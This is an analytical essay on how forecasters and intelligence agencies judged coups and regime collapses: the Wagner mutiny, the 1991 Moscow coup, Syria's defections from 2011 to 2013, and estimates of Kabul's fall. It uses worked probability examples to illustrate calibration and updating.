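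The forecast's defenders have a good case. Wagner had taken a large city almost unopposed, a company of soldiers had surrendered without a fight, and most of the troops who might have blocked the road were in Ukraine. Once people expect the rebels to win, further defections can come quickly, as the cascade models in the previous section imply. The question also counted a stalemate as a yes. The 58% forecast wasn't confident either. It left a 42% chance of what happened, and its score of 0.34 is only moderately worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. A single crisis also can't show that a group is badly calibrated.

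Two of the signals that pushed forecasts up were weaker evidence than they looked, though. The first was Putin's speech. The 65% at 06:31 and the 75% at 07:07 may have come from the same forecaster, who was waiting for Putin to speak. Going from 65% to 75% multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which is justified if Putin was 1.6 times as likely to give such a speech before a lasting revolt as before a short one. But a president who meant to negotiate also had reason to sound fierce first. At 13:05 another forecaster called the chance of a quick peace extremely slim because Putin had ordered his forces to resist. Prigozhin turned back a little over five hours later, by the blog's clock.

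The second was the lack of resistance. Soldiers who let a column pass haven't joined it, and may be waiting to see who wins. If the president survives the day, they can say they were loyal all along. Bremmer accepts that many people failed to fire on Wagner, but he saw virtually no defections in the government, the army or the elite. The 06:31 forecaster had said the outcome would depend on how many outsiders joined Wagner, and noted that reports about this conflicted. With videos coming out of Rostov that morning, it was much easier to see how far Wagner had driven than to see that no senior commander had publicly joined it.

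Observers could also easily overlook Prigozhin's aims. He had asked for the removal of two men, and a leader with that aim may settle for less. Tatiana Stanovaya, who heads the Russia consultancy R.Politik, wrote on 25 June that Prigozhin had mutinied out of desperation and wasn't trying to take over the Kremlin. She said that observers had at first missed important details because they had little information and no time for analysis (her post is reproduced in Balloon Juice, 2023).

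## Moscow, August 1991: a coup by the heads of the security state

Prigozhin had a private army but no power base in Moscow. The men who tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in August 1991 ran the country's army, police and secret police, yet their coup collapsed within three days. Four months earlier, US intelligence analysts had described how such a coup might fail. During the coup, some journalists wrote as if Gorbachev had already fallen.

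### Who the plotters were

Gorbachev planned to sign a Union Treaty on 20 August that would transfer much of the central government's power to the Soviet republics. On 18 August, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup*, five officials arrived at his holiday home at Foros, in Crimea, to persuade him to endorse a state of emergency. He angrily refused, so they kept him there under house arrest. The next morning state television broadcast *Swan Lake*, and a committee of eight announced that Gorbachev was sick and that it was taking power.

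Savranskaya (2011), in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*, identifies the coup's leaders as the KGB head, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov. The interior minister, Boris Pugo, and the prime minister, Valentin Pavlov, also sat on the coup committee. The vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, became acting president.

On paper, the plotters' position was about as strong as it could be. Three of the eight controlled nearly all the armed forces in the country between them, and in Albrecht and colleagues' data, officers with posts like Yazov's succeeded about three times in four. Yanayev gave the committee a semblance of legality, since a vice-president could stand in for a sick president. A colonel could serve the coup by following the defence minister's orders as usual, without choosing to join a rebellion.

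### Why the troops did nothing

The plotters' worst mistake was to leave Boris Yeltsin free. He was the newly elected president of Russia, the largest republic, and their most popular opponent. In *The Inside Story of the Failed Coup*, written with Berdy, Yeltsin's aide Gennady Burbulis recalls finding him at his country house outside Moscow on the morning of 19 August, fuming about the coup. Later that day Yeltsin climbed onto an armoured vehicle outside the Russian parliament and called for resistance. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported that evening that he had addressed a crowd of about 5,000 and that ten tanks, said to be loyal to him, had taken up positions nearby.

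The plotters had also told very few people about their plan. Berkowitz and Richelson write in *The CIA Vindicated* that many army and KGB units never learned their mission and that much of the military leadership didn't know about the coup until it had begun. The committee made little effort to shut down radio and television stations that might oppose it. Alan Philps, a former Moscow correspondent, recalls in an article for the policy institute CEPA that the tanks set out so late that they got stuck in rush-hour traffic. Young men then used the tanks' own steel towropes to hitch them together.

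Some commanders ignored their orders. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Experts Saw Coup--and Its Failure--Coming* (1991), US officials told reporters that units in the Baltic republics had deliberately failed to arrest independence leaders and that commanders near Leningrad had not moved their troops into the city centre. Kryuchkov assured Yeltsin during the coup that the army wouldn't storm the parliament. An officer who could see Yeltsin giving speeches had good reason to doubt that the committee was winning, and little to lose by waiting another day.

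The soldiers' inaction in 1991 hurt the plotters, who needed someone to attack the Russian parliament building. In 2023 inaction helped Prigozhin, because he only needed soldiers to let his forces through. A forecaster who hears that the army isn't moving therefore has to work out which side needs it to move.

The attack never came. On the evening of 21 August, US time, Yeltsin called President George H.W. Bush and told him that two Russian officials had brought Gorbachev back to Moscow unharmed (White House, *Telcon with Boris Yeltsin, President of the Russian Republic, USSR*, 1991).

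### What the CIA had warned of

In April 1991 the White House was already worried about who would follow Gorbachev. Gompert and Hewett (1991), in *The Gorbachev Succession*, asked the CIA to produce within three weeks an analysis that only they and two senior colleagues would see. The same month George Kolt, head of the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis, wrote *The Soviet Cauldron* for the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff.

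Kolt argued that army, police and KGB leaders were preparing to use force broadly in politics. They were retiring or sidelining officers with democratic leanings. On 28 March they had moved some 50,000 troops into Moscow without difficulty, which suggested they had a command structure for doing it again. He then described how a coup would probably unfold.

| What Kolt expected in April | What happened in August |
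| --- | --- |
| The plotters arrest or kill Yeltsin and other democratic leaders | Yeltsin remained free |
| They seize all the media and restore full censorship | They used state television but left other stations on air |
| They form a "committee of national salvation", probably under another name | They formed the State Committee on the State of Emergency |
| They have few troops they can count on, and those may not hold together if the democrats resist | The democrats resisted and key units disobeyed |

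Kolt thought such a coup had poor long-term prospects and that even short-term success was "far from assured". He overestimated the plotters' competence but correctly identified their weakness.

In June the CIA and other agencies issued a joint estimate of where the country might be in five years. They wrote that a hardline takeover, one of their scenarios, could unravel quickly if the new rulers failed to crush the democrats, if Yeltsin escaped arrest and rallied resistance, or if the military proved unreliable. All three happened. Conditional forecasts like this are useful because someone watching the news on 19 August could check the conditions within hours. But the agencies also wrote that force might bring "stability" for a few years, so a successful coup would have fit their forecast too.

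None of this was a prediction that a coup would occur at a given time. The agencies' previous estimate, from November 1990, had ranked military intervention among the less likely scenarios for the coming year, according to CIA's *At Cold War's End*. The June estimate explicitly focused on the implications of each scenario rather than its probability. Analysts who warn of a coup for months without giving a probability will look prescient if one happens, because nobody will count the earlier months without a coup against them.

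The last warning came in President Bush's intelligence briefing on the morning of 17 August, which led with signs of last-minute opposition to the Union Treaty. It also cited Alexander Yakovlev, a former aide to Gorbachev, who had warned the day before that a Stalinist group was planning a coup. Berkowitz and Richelson report that Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, remembers Bush asking whether to take this seriously. Gates said yes, because the hardliners would lose their last chance once the treaty took effect. But Brent Scowcroft, Gates's boss, denied receiving a warning precise enough to act on, and said any such warning had been "lost in the fog" of daily information.

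Both men may be right. Gates's argument about the treaty, which gave the hardliners a deadline, was good. But Yakovlev had made his warning in public while resigning from the Communist Party, so Bush learned little from that part of the briefing that a careful newspaper reader couldn't have known. Gorbachev told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Bush had phoned to warn him weeks before the coup, with information from Moscow's mayor, and that he hadn't believed it (reported by Emirates 24/7).

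### The first hours

The intelligence agencies had predicted a Soviet crackdown in Lithuania that January because they could see troops moving and communications links being set up. In August they saw much less activity of this kind. Berkowitz and Richelson argue that this made the coup hard to predict but easy to judge once it had begun. Analysts concluded from the missing preparations that the plotters had little chance, and they quickly told the White House.

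The evidence for how confident they were is rather weak. On 21 August, as the coup was collapsing, officials told the Los Angeles Times that it was "obvious" from the first night that the coup was doomed, and that a group of specialists had unanimously agreed within 24 hours that it would soon collapse. Berkowitz and Richelson wrote later still, and set out to defend the agencies. The British ambassador, Rodric Braithwaite, is a better witness because he recorded his view before the coup failed. His telegram of 20 August, which Savranskaya published, described the plotters as indecisive and recommended the strongest possible support for Gorbachev.

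Bush was cautious in public at first. On the morning of 19 August, in *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters in Kennebunkport, Maine* (1991), he said that "coups can fail", but also that it was "too early to say", and that he hoped Yanayev was sincere in promising to continue reform. He called the takeover "extra-constitutional", a mild word that would have let him deal with the new rulers if they won. That night he issued a condemnation, and the next day, in *The President's News Conference in Kennebunkport, Maine, on the Attempted Coup* (1991), he spoke of an "unconstitutional seizure of power" and backed Yeltsin's demand for Gorbachev's return. Berkowitz and Richelson credit the intelligence for this shift. It may have helped, but by then Bush had also seen Yeltsin defy the committee unharmed.

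Some journalists were less careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Fails Bush as Diplomatic Tool* (1991) described Gorbachev as "the man who lost power" and the plotters as "those now in control". Shortly after midnight on 21 August, the presenter in CNN's *Soviet Coup and U.S. Intelligence* (1991) introduced a report on what "the fall of Mikhail Gorbachev" would mean for espionage. These phrases were descriptions rather than forecasts, and Gorbachev was a prisoner at the time, but they gave no sense that the outcome was still open. Under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, the coup could not have counted as a success before about 26 August.

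Commentators were already scoring each other's predictions. On the second day of the coup, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sovietologists' Record Mixed but CIA Nominee Is on the Money* (1991) declared that events had proved Gates, the administration's pessimist, right. He was right that the hardliners were a danger to Gorbachev, but no one yet knew whether they could remove him.

### The coup failed and the state fell

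Anyone who assumed that the Soviet regime would survive if the coup failed was treating two separate questions as one. To use invented numbers, suppose that on 19 August an analyst gives the coup an 80% chance of failing. He thinks the Soviet Union has a 50% chance of breaking up by the end of the year if the coup fails, but only a 5% chance if it succeeds. His overall chance of a break-up is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 41%. Someone who treated the coup's failure as the regime's survival would say 20%, which is the chance of the coup succeeding. For the first analyst, the coup's failure makes a break-up more likely because it discredits the people who were holding the country together.

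This is roughly what happened. According to the National Security Archive (2016), the coup humiliated Gorbachev, discredited the security services and made Yeltsin a hero, which set off the forces that broke up the Union. The Soviet flag came down from the Kremlin on Christmas Day. CIA historians later wrote that the failed coup "finished off the USSR--and Gorbachev himself".

In their June estimate, the agencies warned that if a hardline takeover failed, the result would probably be anarchy and a chaotic disintegration, most likely with civil wars. The USSR did disintegrate, and there was fighting in the Caucasus and Moldova, but Russia and Ukraine separated peacefully. The agencies also stated flatly that the USSR "in its present form" would not exist in five years. It dissolved about six months later, so the forecast may have been of limited help in 1991. If "will not exist" meant a 90%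 chance of collapse over five years, and the risk stayed constant, the chance of a collapse in the first six months was only about 21%. In April, Kolt had expected a slower breakup, with some republics leaving and the rest forming a confederation by the end of the decade, if not earlier.

Even after the coup had failed, many officials found the end of the Soviet state hard to imagine. The analysts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times correctly expected Gorbachev to become a figurehead, but they also discussed whether he would run in a future election for president of the Soviet Union. In the following days, Pick reported in *Disintegration throws West into turmoil* that Western policymakers privately hoped Gorbachev would stay on to restrain Yeltsin. Such hopes were probably hard to separate from forecasts. The Bush administration had supported the Union all year because it feared a violent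 break-up, which one official called "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons".

### "Almost right"

Many experts had been wrong about the Soviet Union since long before the coup. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s, says in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that American liberals feared President Reagan was driving Moscow back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the system could not change at all. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, but afterwards virtually everybody felt that they had been right in some way.

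Tetlock studied these excuses in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly went another way. His participants were professional observers of world politics from universities, think tanks and government, and he had only dozens for any one country. In 1988 he asked Soviet specialists whether the Communist Party would still be firmly in power in 1993, and how confident they were. Nearly as many said yes as said no. He collected similar forecasts about other countries, and after the dates had passed he asked the experts how far they agreed with various explanations of what had happened.

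Experts whose forecasts had failed were more likely to say that the outcome they predicted had nearly occurred. Soviet specialists who had expected the party to survive tended to believe that the hardliners almost won in August 1991, and would have won if they had been more resolute and less drunk, or if officers had obeyed orders to shoot. In the article's other study, which was about the past, experts denied that history could easily have gone differently when that possibility threatened their favourite theories. Both habits were strongest in people who scored high on a measure of need for closure and simplicity. The samples were small, and Tetlock measured patterns across groups, so his results can't show that any particular excuse was false.

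The excuse is partly valid here, since the June estimate had already named Yeltsin's escape as a weak point, and a competent KGB could surely have arrested him. But the specialists had predicted that the party would rule in 1993, which required much more than a successful coup in 1991. If, for example, the coup had a 60% chance of succeeding with Yeltsin in prison, and the victors then had a 50% chance of keeping the party in power until 1993, the forecast would have had only a 30% chance of coming true. Kolt had thought that even a successful takeover would fail within a few years.

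Specialists who excuse a wrong forecast by saying that the hardliners nearly won should also become less confident in similar forecasts, but they seldom do. Suppose a specialist in 1988 thinks the Communist Party is equally likely to be strong or weak. He gives it an 80% chance of still ruling in 1993 if it is strong, and 30% if it is weak. When it falls, his belief that it was strong should drop from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or 22%. If he then decides that the hardliners nearly won, and that even a strong party had only a 50% chance of surviving, his belief drops only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7), or 42%, and he keeps most of his theory. But then his 80% should have been 50%, and he should be less confident the next time he forecasts that a strong ruling party will survive. Tetlock later had experts state such probabilities in advance, and found that those who were wrong changed their minds much less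 than their own probabilities required.

A forecaster can fairly claim to have been "almost right" if he said beforehand what the outcome depended on, or gave a probability low enough to allow for bad luck, but only if he also considers whether his successes were almost wrong. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, uses the economist Albert Hirschman's term "self-subversion" for this willingness to argue against oneself, and considers it integral to how the most accurate forecasters think. For instance, a conservative who admires Reagan would admit that the Soviet Union might have fallen without him.

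US officials who called the coup doomed from the start said they had predicted its failure, which they attributed to the plotters' incompetence. Yet in June their own agencies had written that a coup's outcome might depend on whether one man escaped.

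## Syria, 2011–2013: defections that did not bring down Assad

The crisis in Syria went on for years, unlike the three-day Moscow coup, so forecasters had many chances to check and revise their predictions. Soldiers began deserting President Bashar al-Assad in 2011, and in the summer of 2012 a well-connected general, an ambassador and the prime minister defected too. Most of the US officials working on Syria had expected Assad to be gone by the end of 2011, and Israel's defence minister repeatedly said that he had weeks left, but he stayed in power until December 2024.

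### From desertions to the prime minister's flight

The uprising began in March 2011 in the southern city of Dar'a, after the security services tortured schoolchildren who had chanted against the regime. According to *The Syrian Military's "Fervent Support" of Bashar al-Assad*, a book chapter on why the army stayed loyal, protests had spread to most of the country by July, when Assad decided to rely on the army to end them. In December 2011, Frederic Hof, who led the State Department's work on Syria, told a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing that several thousand soldiers appeared to have deserted, but that the rebels' Free Syrian Army didn't seem to be organised like a conventional army (*Confronting Damascus*, 2012). As far as he could tell, the opposition held no territory.

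People in more senior positions began to defect in July 2012. Yezid Sayigh, a specialist in Arab armies, listed that month's blows to the regime in *Is the Syrian Regime's Fall Imminent—Again?*, published on 26 July (Sayigh 2012). Manaf Tlass, a Republican Guard brigade commander and close associate of Assad, defected first. Nawaf Fares, the ambassador to Iraq, soon became the first senior diplomat to join the opposition. Rebels attacked in Damascus and Aleppo, the two largest cities, and captured several border crossings. On 18 July a bomb killed several of the regime's security chiefs, including the defence minister and Assad's brother-in-law. On 6 August, news broke that the prime minister, Riad Hijab, had fled to Jordan, two months after Assad appointed him.

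### Forecasts with deadlines

In 2015 eight senior policymakers recalled in the Miami Herald's *Obama administration still predicts 'Assad's days are numbered'* that in late 2011 President Obama's whole foreign-policy team, apart from a couple of holdouts, thought Assad would be out by the holidays. The team argued only over whether he would go by Thanksgiving or by Christmas.

Ehud Barak, the Israeli defence minister, made similar forecasts in public. The Jerusalem Post's *Wishful thinking or faulty intelligence?* (2012) lists eight of them between June 2011 and February 2012. He first gave Assad three to six months. When that period ended in December, he made a new forecast with a shorter time frame.

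The defections of July 2012 set off another round of predictions that Assad would fall. That month Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, cited them as evidence that "the sand is running out of the hourglass" (Washington Times, 2013). Others cut their estimates of how long the regime would last from months to weeks. *Is the End Near in Damascus?* (White and Tabler, 2012) summarises a talk that December in which Jeffrey White, a former senior defence intelligence officer, said that the regime appeared to have only a few weeks left.

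| Date | Forecaster | How long Assad had left | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 June 2011 | Ehud Barak | "Another quarter or two" | No |
| Autumn 2011 | Most US officials working on Syria | Until Thanksgiving or Christmas | No |
| 15 December 2011 | Ehud Barak | Gone before Passover, on 6 April | No |
| 2 January 2012 | Ehud Barak | No more than a few weeks | No |
| 16 February 2012 | Ehud Barak | Weeks | No |
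| 26 July 2012 | Sayigh | More than weeks, with the crisis lasting at least until the end of the year | Yes |
| 20 December 2012 | Jeffrey White | A few weeks | No |

White had better evidence than a list of defectors. He estimated that the regime was losing 1,000 dead and 4,000 wounded a month. It had failed to retake Aleppo, and videos showed its troops "looking and acting like a defeated army". But casualty figures measure only losses, and White could not know how many replacements would arrive from abroad. He considered five ways the war might end, and thought the regime could not retreat in an orderly way to Damascus or the coast. A year later, US intelligence agencies expected Assad to keep key areas near Lebanon and the Mediterranean for the foreseeable future.

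The Israeli army was more careful than Barak. In February 2012 its chief of staff declined to predict when Assad would fall. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF assessment predicts Assad in power through 2013*, a senior army official called the prediction that Assad would fall within the first year of the uprising "wrong". The official correctly expected Assad to lose some cities but keep Damascus.

### The people who doubted it

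Lieutenant General Ronald Burgess, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, testified to a US Senate committee on the same day in February 2012 that Barak predicted that Assad would fall within weeks. Burgess said in his written statement that the Syrian army was still a "viable, cohesive, and effective force" despite some desertions, and that the two sides were in a stalemate.

Burgess was right about the army, but he didn't predict that Assad would last. In the same statement, he called the regime's long-term survival unlikely and said that nobody could be certain when or how the stalemate would break. He also described Yemen's regime as cohesive, although dissident army units there were fighting the government, and Yemen's president gave up power later that month. So the label "cohesive" was less informative than it looks in hindsight.

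In December 2011 Hof called the regime the equivalent of "Dead Man Walking" and did not see it surviving. But he also said that it was very difficult to tell how much time it had, and that Assad might hang on for a while if he kept his "killing machine" intact. In 2015 he recalled that he and a few colleagues had warned that Assad could stretch the conflict out considerably. The transcript partly supports this, but "Dead Man Walking" got the attention. The blog post *Fred Hof* (2011) pointed out that most reports treated the phrase as a remark about Assad personally, when Hof had been speaking of the regime. The difference between the leader and the regime was smaller than in Moscow or Harare, because by "the regime" Hof meant Assad's family and their relatives, the Makhloufs.

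Ryan Crocker, US ambassador in Damascus from 1998 to 2001, told the Miami Herald in 2015 that he had never believed Assad would soon fall. Assad's father had crushed an Islamist revolt in 1982, and Crocker thought that this had radicalised the opposition and made the regime more tenacious. But in 2011 he was ambassador in Kabul. Hardly anyone asked him about Syria, and he didn't volunteer his opinion. His reasoning is persuasive, but he gave it after Assad was known to have survived.

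Sayigh published his doubts eight days after the bombing, when they were hardest to hold. He accepted that the regime could not sustain its losses indefinitely. But he noted that it kept responding to new challenges with more force, which suggested that it still had reserves, and that the rebels could hold almost no ground for long. He wrote that only the defection of an entire army brigade could set off a chain reaction and bring the regime down sooner than expected. He was less accurate about what would happen instead. Although he warned that any deal would probably fall apart, he thought a serious opening for a negotiated settlement was much more likely than imminent collapse, and no settlement came.

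### Who left and who stayed

Tlass commanded a brigade but defected without it. He, Fares and Hijab were all Sunni Muslims, like most Syrians. The officers who controlled the army's most important units were mostly Alawites, members of the Assads' religious minority, which makes up about 12% of the population. The regime recruited the Republican Guard and the Fourth Armoured Division heavily from Alawites, and the president's brother Maher effectively ran the Fourth. It relied on these units because most conscripts were Sunnis, whom it trusted much less.

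Senior officers could have tried to save themselves by replacing Assad with another Alawite or a Sunni figurehead. Syria had a history of coups, and Assad's father had come to power in one. *The Syrian Military's "Fervent Support" of Bashar al-Assad* argues that they had little to gain and much to lose by switching sides, particularly once the uprising had turned into a sectarian war. The regime also kept them under close control. This explanation is plausible, but the author had already observed the loyalty it explains, and the chapter describes the generals' long-term thinking as an open question.

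Fear of what would follow Assad also held back civilians. Hof told Congress that the worries of Christians, Alawites and other minorities were probably the main reason central Damascus and Aleppo had stayed quiet.

In the cascade models described earlier, this amounts to two groups of officers with very different thresholds. Suppose that 30 of an army's 100 commanders will leave once a few others have, and the other 70 will leave only after 50 have gone. The first 30 leave in quick succession, and then the defections stop. During those weeks, a count of departures would look much like the start of a real collapse. The remaining army may even be more reliable, since the doubters have left.

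Like Putin's speech during the Wagner mutiny, Tlass's defection was weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst in June 2012 thinks there is a 20% chance that the regime is close to collapse. The chance that a prominent Sunni will defect that summer is 90% if the regime is close to collapse and 60% if it isn't. Tlass's defection should then raise the analyst's estimate only to 27%.

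The brigade defection Sayigh discussed would be a much better test. Suppose a whole brigade has a 50% chance of changing sides if the regime is close to collapse and a 2% chance otherwise. Its defection alone would raise the estimated chance that the regime is close to collapse from 20% to 86%. If no brigade defects by the end of the summer, the estimate should fall. If the two signals are otherwise independent, Tlass's defection and the lack of a brigade defection together leave it at 16%, slightly lower than before he left.

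### Help from Iran and Hezbollah

*Behind Assad's Comeback, a Mismatch in Commitments* (Entous and Gorman, 2014) reports that the CIA noticed a change in the Syrian army's tactics in the second half of 2012. Iranian advisers were helping the army and had cracked the rebels' battlefield communications. Iran was also pressing Hassan Nasrallah, leader of the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, to send large numbers of fighters. US intelligence showed that he resisted at first, and agencies believed Hezbollah's leaders were worried about a backlash at home. He then sent the fighters, which made Assad strong enough to survive but not to win.

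The early intelligence on Nasrallah may well have been accurate. He was reluctant and later changed his mind. A leader's current views are of limited help in forecasting what he will do when his ally is about to lose.

Hof and Robert Ford, the last US ambassador in Damascus before the embassy closed, both said in 2015 that Assad would not have survived so long without Iran and Hezbollah. They are probably right, but this excuses only some of the failed forecasts. Hezbollah's surge came in 2013, too late to explain why Assad was still president after Christmas 2011, or several weeks after the bombing. Iran's earlier support was publicly known, and in February 2012 The Jerusalem Post was already describing it as unprecedented.

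By the end of 2013 the CIA's deputy director had privately told lawmakers that, based on the history of insurgencies, the civil war could last another decade or more. Assad fell eleven years later. That forecast started from a base rate for how long such wars last, which the forecasts of Christmas 2011 seem to have lacked.

### The pull of Tunis and Cairo

The former policymakers most often cited the other Arab uprisings when asked why they had been so wrong. Tunisia's president had fled in January 2011 after four weeks of protests, and Egypt's Hosni Mubarak had resigned the next month after 18 days. Hof recalled that some officials thought Assad less impressive than these men and saw no reason why he should outlast them. Clinton made the comparison openly in February 2012, when she said that people around Assad were hedging their bets. She said this had happened "in other settings" and that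 she thought the same would begin to happen in Syria.

Comparing Syria with other Arab countries was reasonable in the spring of 2011. US analysts had just misjudged several regimes they considered stable, and they had few sources inside Syria. In 2011, uprisings threatened the rulers of five other Arab countries: Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Bahrain. By the end of November, four of the five had lost power or agreed to give it up. An analyst could easily have inferred from this an 80% chance that Assad would fall.

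But five revolts that inspired one another are a tiny reference class, and the 80% figure has no time limit. By the autumn, the quick cases were also no longer relevant, because the Tunisian and Egyptian presidents had fallen within weeks when their armies would not save them, whereas Assad's army had been fighting for him for months. Libya's war had lasted about eight months, but NATO had bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces, and Hof told Congress that nobody wanted to militarise the situation in Syria.

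Bahrain may have been the closest match to Syria. Its royal family belongs to a religious minority, recruits its security forces largely from that minority, and put down a mass uprising in March 2011 with help from Saudi troops. The former officials mentioned Tunisia, Egypt and Libya to the Miami Herald, but not Bahrain. P.J. Crowley, who had been Clinton's spokesman, later said the comparison with Tunisia and Egypt was a mistake because Syria's security forces had chosen the Assad family over the people.

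### What the forecasting tournament asked

From 2011 to 2015, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services ran forecasting tournaments between university teams. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers, won. Its leaders describe the contest in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). The questions had exact wording and closing dates, unlike the prediction that Assad's "days are numbered".

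*Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, lists the questions forecasters were asked about Syria. On 8 November 2011, while people in Washington were debating whether Assad would fall by Thanksgiving or by Christmas, the organisers asked whether he would remain president through 31 January 2012, which he did. On 18 June 2012 they asked when he would leave office, and kept the question open until the end of March 2013. They also asked whether a civil war would break out, whether Syria would use chemical weapons and whether the rebels would take Aleppo.

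The June question is a nearly ideal test of how forecasters react to sudden defections because it opened before Tlass left and was still open after the bombing and the prime minister's flight. Moore and colleagues list the questions without the crowd's answers, so their list doesn't show whether the crowd overreacted in July.

### Three months or six

An experiment on whether Assad would fall produced numerical results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, suspected that forecasters would ignore the time limit in a question. They would weigh arguments for the regime's fall, such as mass desertions, against arguments for its survival, such as well-armed supporters, and turn their overall impression into a probability.

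Barbara Mellers, one of the Good Judgment Project's leaders, tested this by asking one randomly chosen group how likely the regime was to fall within three months, and another how likely it was to fall within six. She put the same questions to ordinary forecasters and to superforecasters, the top 2% from earlier rounds. The last column below shows the probability, implied by each pair of answers, that the regime falls in the second three months if it survives the first three. For the superforecasters it is (0.24 − 0.15)/0.85, or 11%.

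| Group | Falls within three months | Falls within six months | Implied chance in months four to six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 11% |

Taken together, the ordinary forecasters' answers imply that the regime was in great danger for the first three months and in almost none for the next three. At a constant risk, a 40% chance over three months would mean 1 − 0.6² = 64% over six. The superforecasters' 15% over three months would mean 28% over six, not far from their answer of 24%.

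Forecasters can be right to give similar probabilities for shorter and longer periods if nearly all the risk falls within the next few days, as when a column of tanks is driving towards the capital. But Syria in early 2012 was in a stalemate, and nothing suggested that the first three months would be 24 times as dangerous as the next three.

Nobody saw both versions of the question, so no individual contradicted himself. This makes the mistake hard for people to notice in their own judgment. An official who says that Assad has weeks left may instead be judging how weak the regime looks.

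The Assad result is unusually extreme. In the other examples Mellers and her colleagues studied, ordinary forecasters did adjust their answers to the deadline, though less than they should have. Because the regime survived, the superforecasters also earned better Brier scores (0.02 and 0.06, against 0.16 and 0.17), but any low forecast would have scored well. Even the superforecasters were not especially confident that Assad would survive, since a 15% risk every three months adds up to a 48% chance of falling within a year.

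### What "his days are numbered" meant

The White House began saying that Assad's "days are numbered" when it thought he would soon be gone, and kept saying it long afterwards. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called Assad's hold on power "increasingly beleaguered" (UPI, 2013) and told senators that the standard answer was "His days are numbered. We just don't know the number." A State Department spokesman confirmed in July 2015 that the line was still in use. One former policymaker complained that the earth's days are also numbered, since the sun will eventually destroy it.

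The phrase can't be proved wrong as a forecast, but it makes more sense as a signal. If officers back the side they expect to win, a US president who declares Assad finished might persuade some of them to defect. Clinton's remark about people hedging their bets may have had the same purpose. Public statements of this kind are therefore poor evidence of what officials believed.

Officials' private statements and planning are better evidence of what they believed. Entous and Gorman report that senior US officials told visiting Arab delegations that Assad could be out "within months", and that some of the visitors scoffed. The administration had no backup plan in case he stayed, according to the Miami Herald. This suggests that many officials did believe he would fall soon, at least until the middle of 2012.

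Intelligence chiefs were usually more careful in public. Reuters (2012) reports that when a senator asked on 31 January 2012 whether Assad's fall was inevitable, Clapper answered that it was a question of time but could take a long time. ABC News' *'Question of Time' Before Syria's Assad Falls, Top US Intel Official Says* (2012) adds that Clapper cited the divisions in the opposition, and that the CIA director, David Petraeus, generally agreed. The caveat was sensible, but listeners could still focus on either the expected fall or the possible delay.

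Officials also find it awkward to withdraw a signal. In March 2013 Obama said that Assad's departure was a matter of when, not if, although his intelligence services were already detecting signs of Hezbollah's build-up. That July the country's top general, Martin Dempsey, told senators that the tide seemed to have turned in Assad's favour (quoted in Simeone, *Dempsey, Winnefeld Discuss Syria at Confirmation Hearing*). By 2014, according to OODA Loop, Clapper was describing Assad as stronger than when he had agreed to give up his chemical weapons in 2013.

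Assad fled to Russia on 8 December 2024, 4,861 days after Obama first called for him to go. His fall gives some support to Burgess, who had thought long-term survival unlikely, and to Ford, who still maintained in 2015 that Assad would eventually lose a war of attrition. It does not support the forecasts that he would fall within weeks. A ruler with a constant 10% chance of losing power each year has a 75% chance of falling within 13 years, but only about a 1% chance of falling in the next six weeks.

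## Kabul 2021 and Damascus 2024: collapses that came faster than forecast

Many forecasters underestimated the danger to the Afghan government before the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and to Assad before rebels took Damascus in December 2024. They had overrated the danger to Assad in 2011 and 2012, and they also overrated the danger to Putin in June 2023. The Afghan and Syrian governments both had armies that were large on paper, but most of the remaining resistance in each country gave way within two weeks. US officials were warning three days before Kabul fell that it might fall in 90 days, and a US official saw no immediate danger to Assad's regime three days before he fled.

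Forecasts can lag behind a collapse because forecasters don't expect the crisis at all, see it begin but raise their probability of collapse too slowly, or rightly expect the regime to fall but get the date wrong. Failing to expect a crisis isn't always an error, since a well-calibrated forecaster who gives each of 100 regimes a 3% chance of falling this year should expect about three of them to fall. Slow updating is harder to excuse, because the evidence is already in the news.

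### Estimates of when Kabul would fall

In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan, and President Biden went ahead with the withdrawal in 2021. US intelligence agencies had long predicted that the Taliban would eventually win, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, but they disagreed about when. The Wall Street Journal later reviewed summaries of nearly two dozen classified assessments and called them "scattershot", in an article excerpted in AllSides' *Four U.S. Intelligence Agencies Produced Extensive Reports on Afghanistan* (2021).

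The table lists the main estimates. Daily Sabah took the first two from the Journal's review, and the third comes from OODA Loop's *Afghan Government Could Collapse Six Months After U.S. Withdrawal*. Martinez and Finnegan (2021) reported the fourth in *US military analysis says Kabul could fall to Taliban in 90 days*. The last comes from leaked minutes of a German crisis meeting, described in DW's *German spies saw Kabul fall as 'rather unlikely'*.

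| Date in 2021 | Forecaster | Estimate | Days until Kabul fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 May | CIA | The government falls by the end of the year | 90 |
| By mid-June | US intelligence | The Taliban take full control within two years | 60 or more |
| June | US intelligence | The government could fall as soon as six months after the US withdrawal | 46 or more |
| 12 August | US military | Kabul could be isolated in 30 to 60 days and fall in 90 | 3 |
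| 13 August | German intelligence | The Taliban are "rather unlikely" to seize Kabul before the US withdrawal is complete | 2 |

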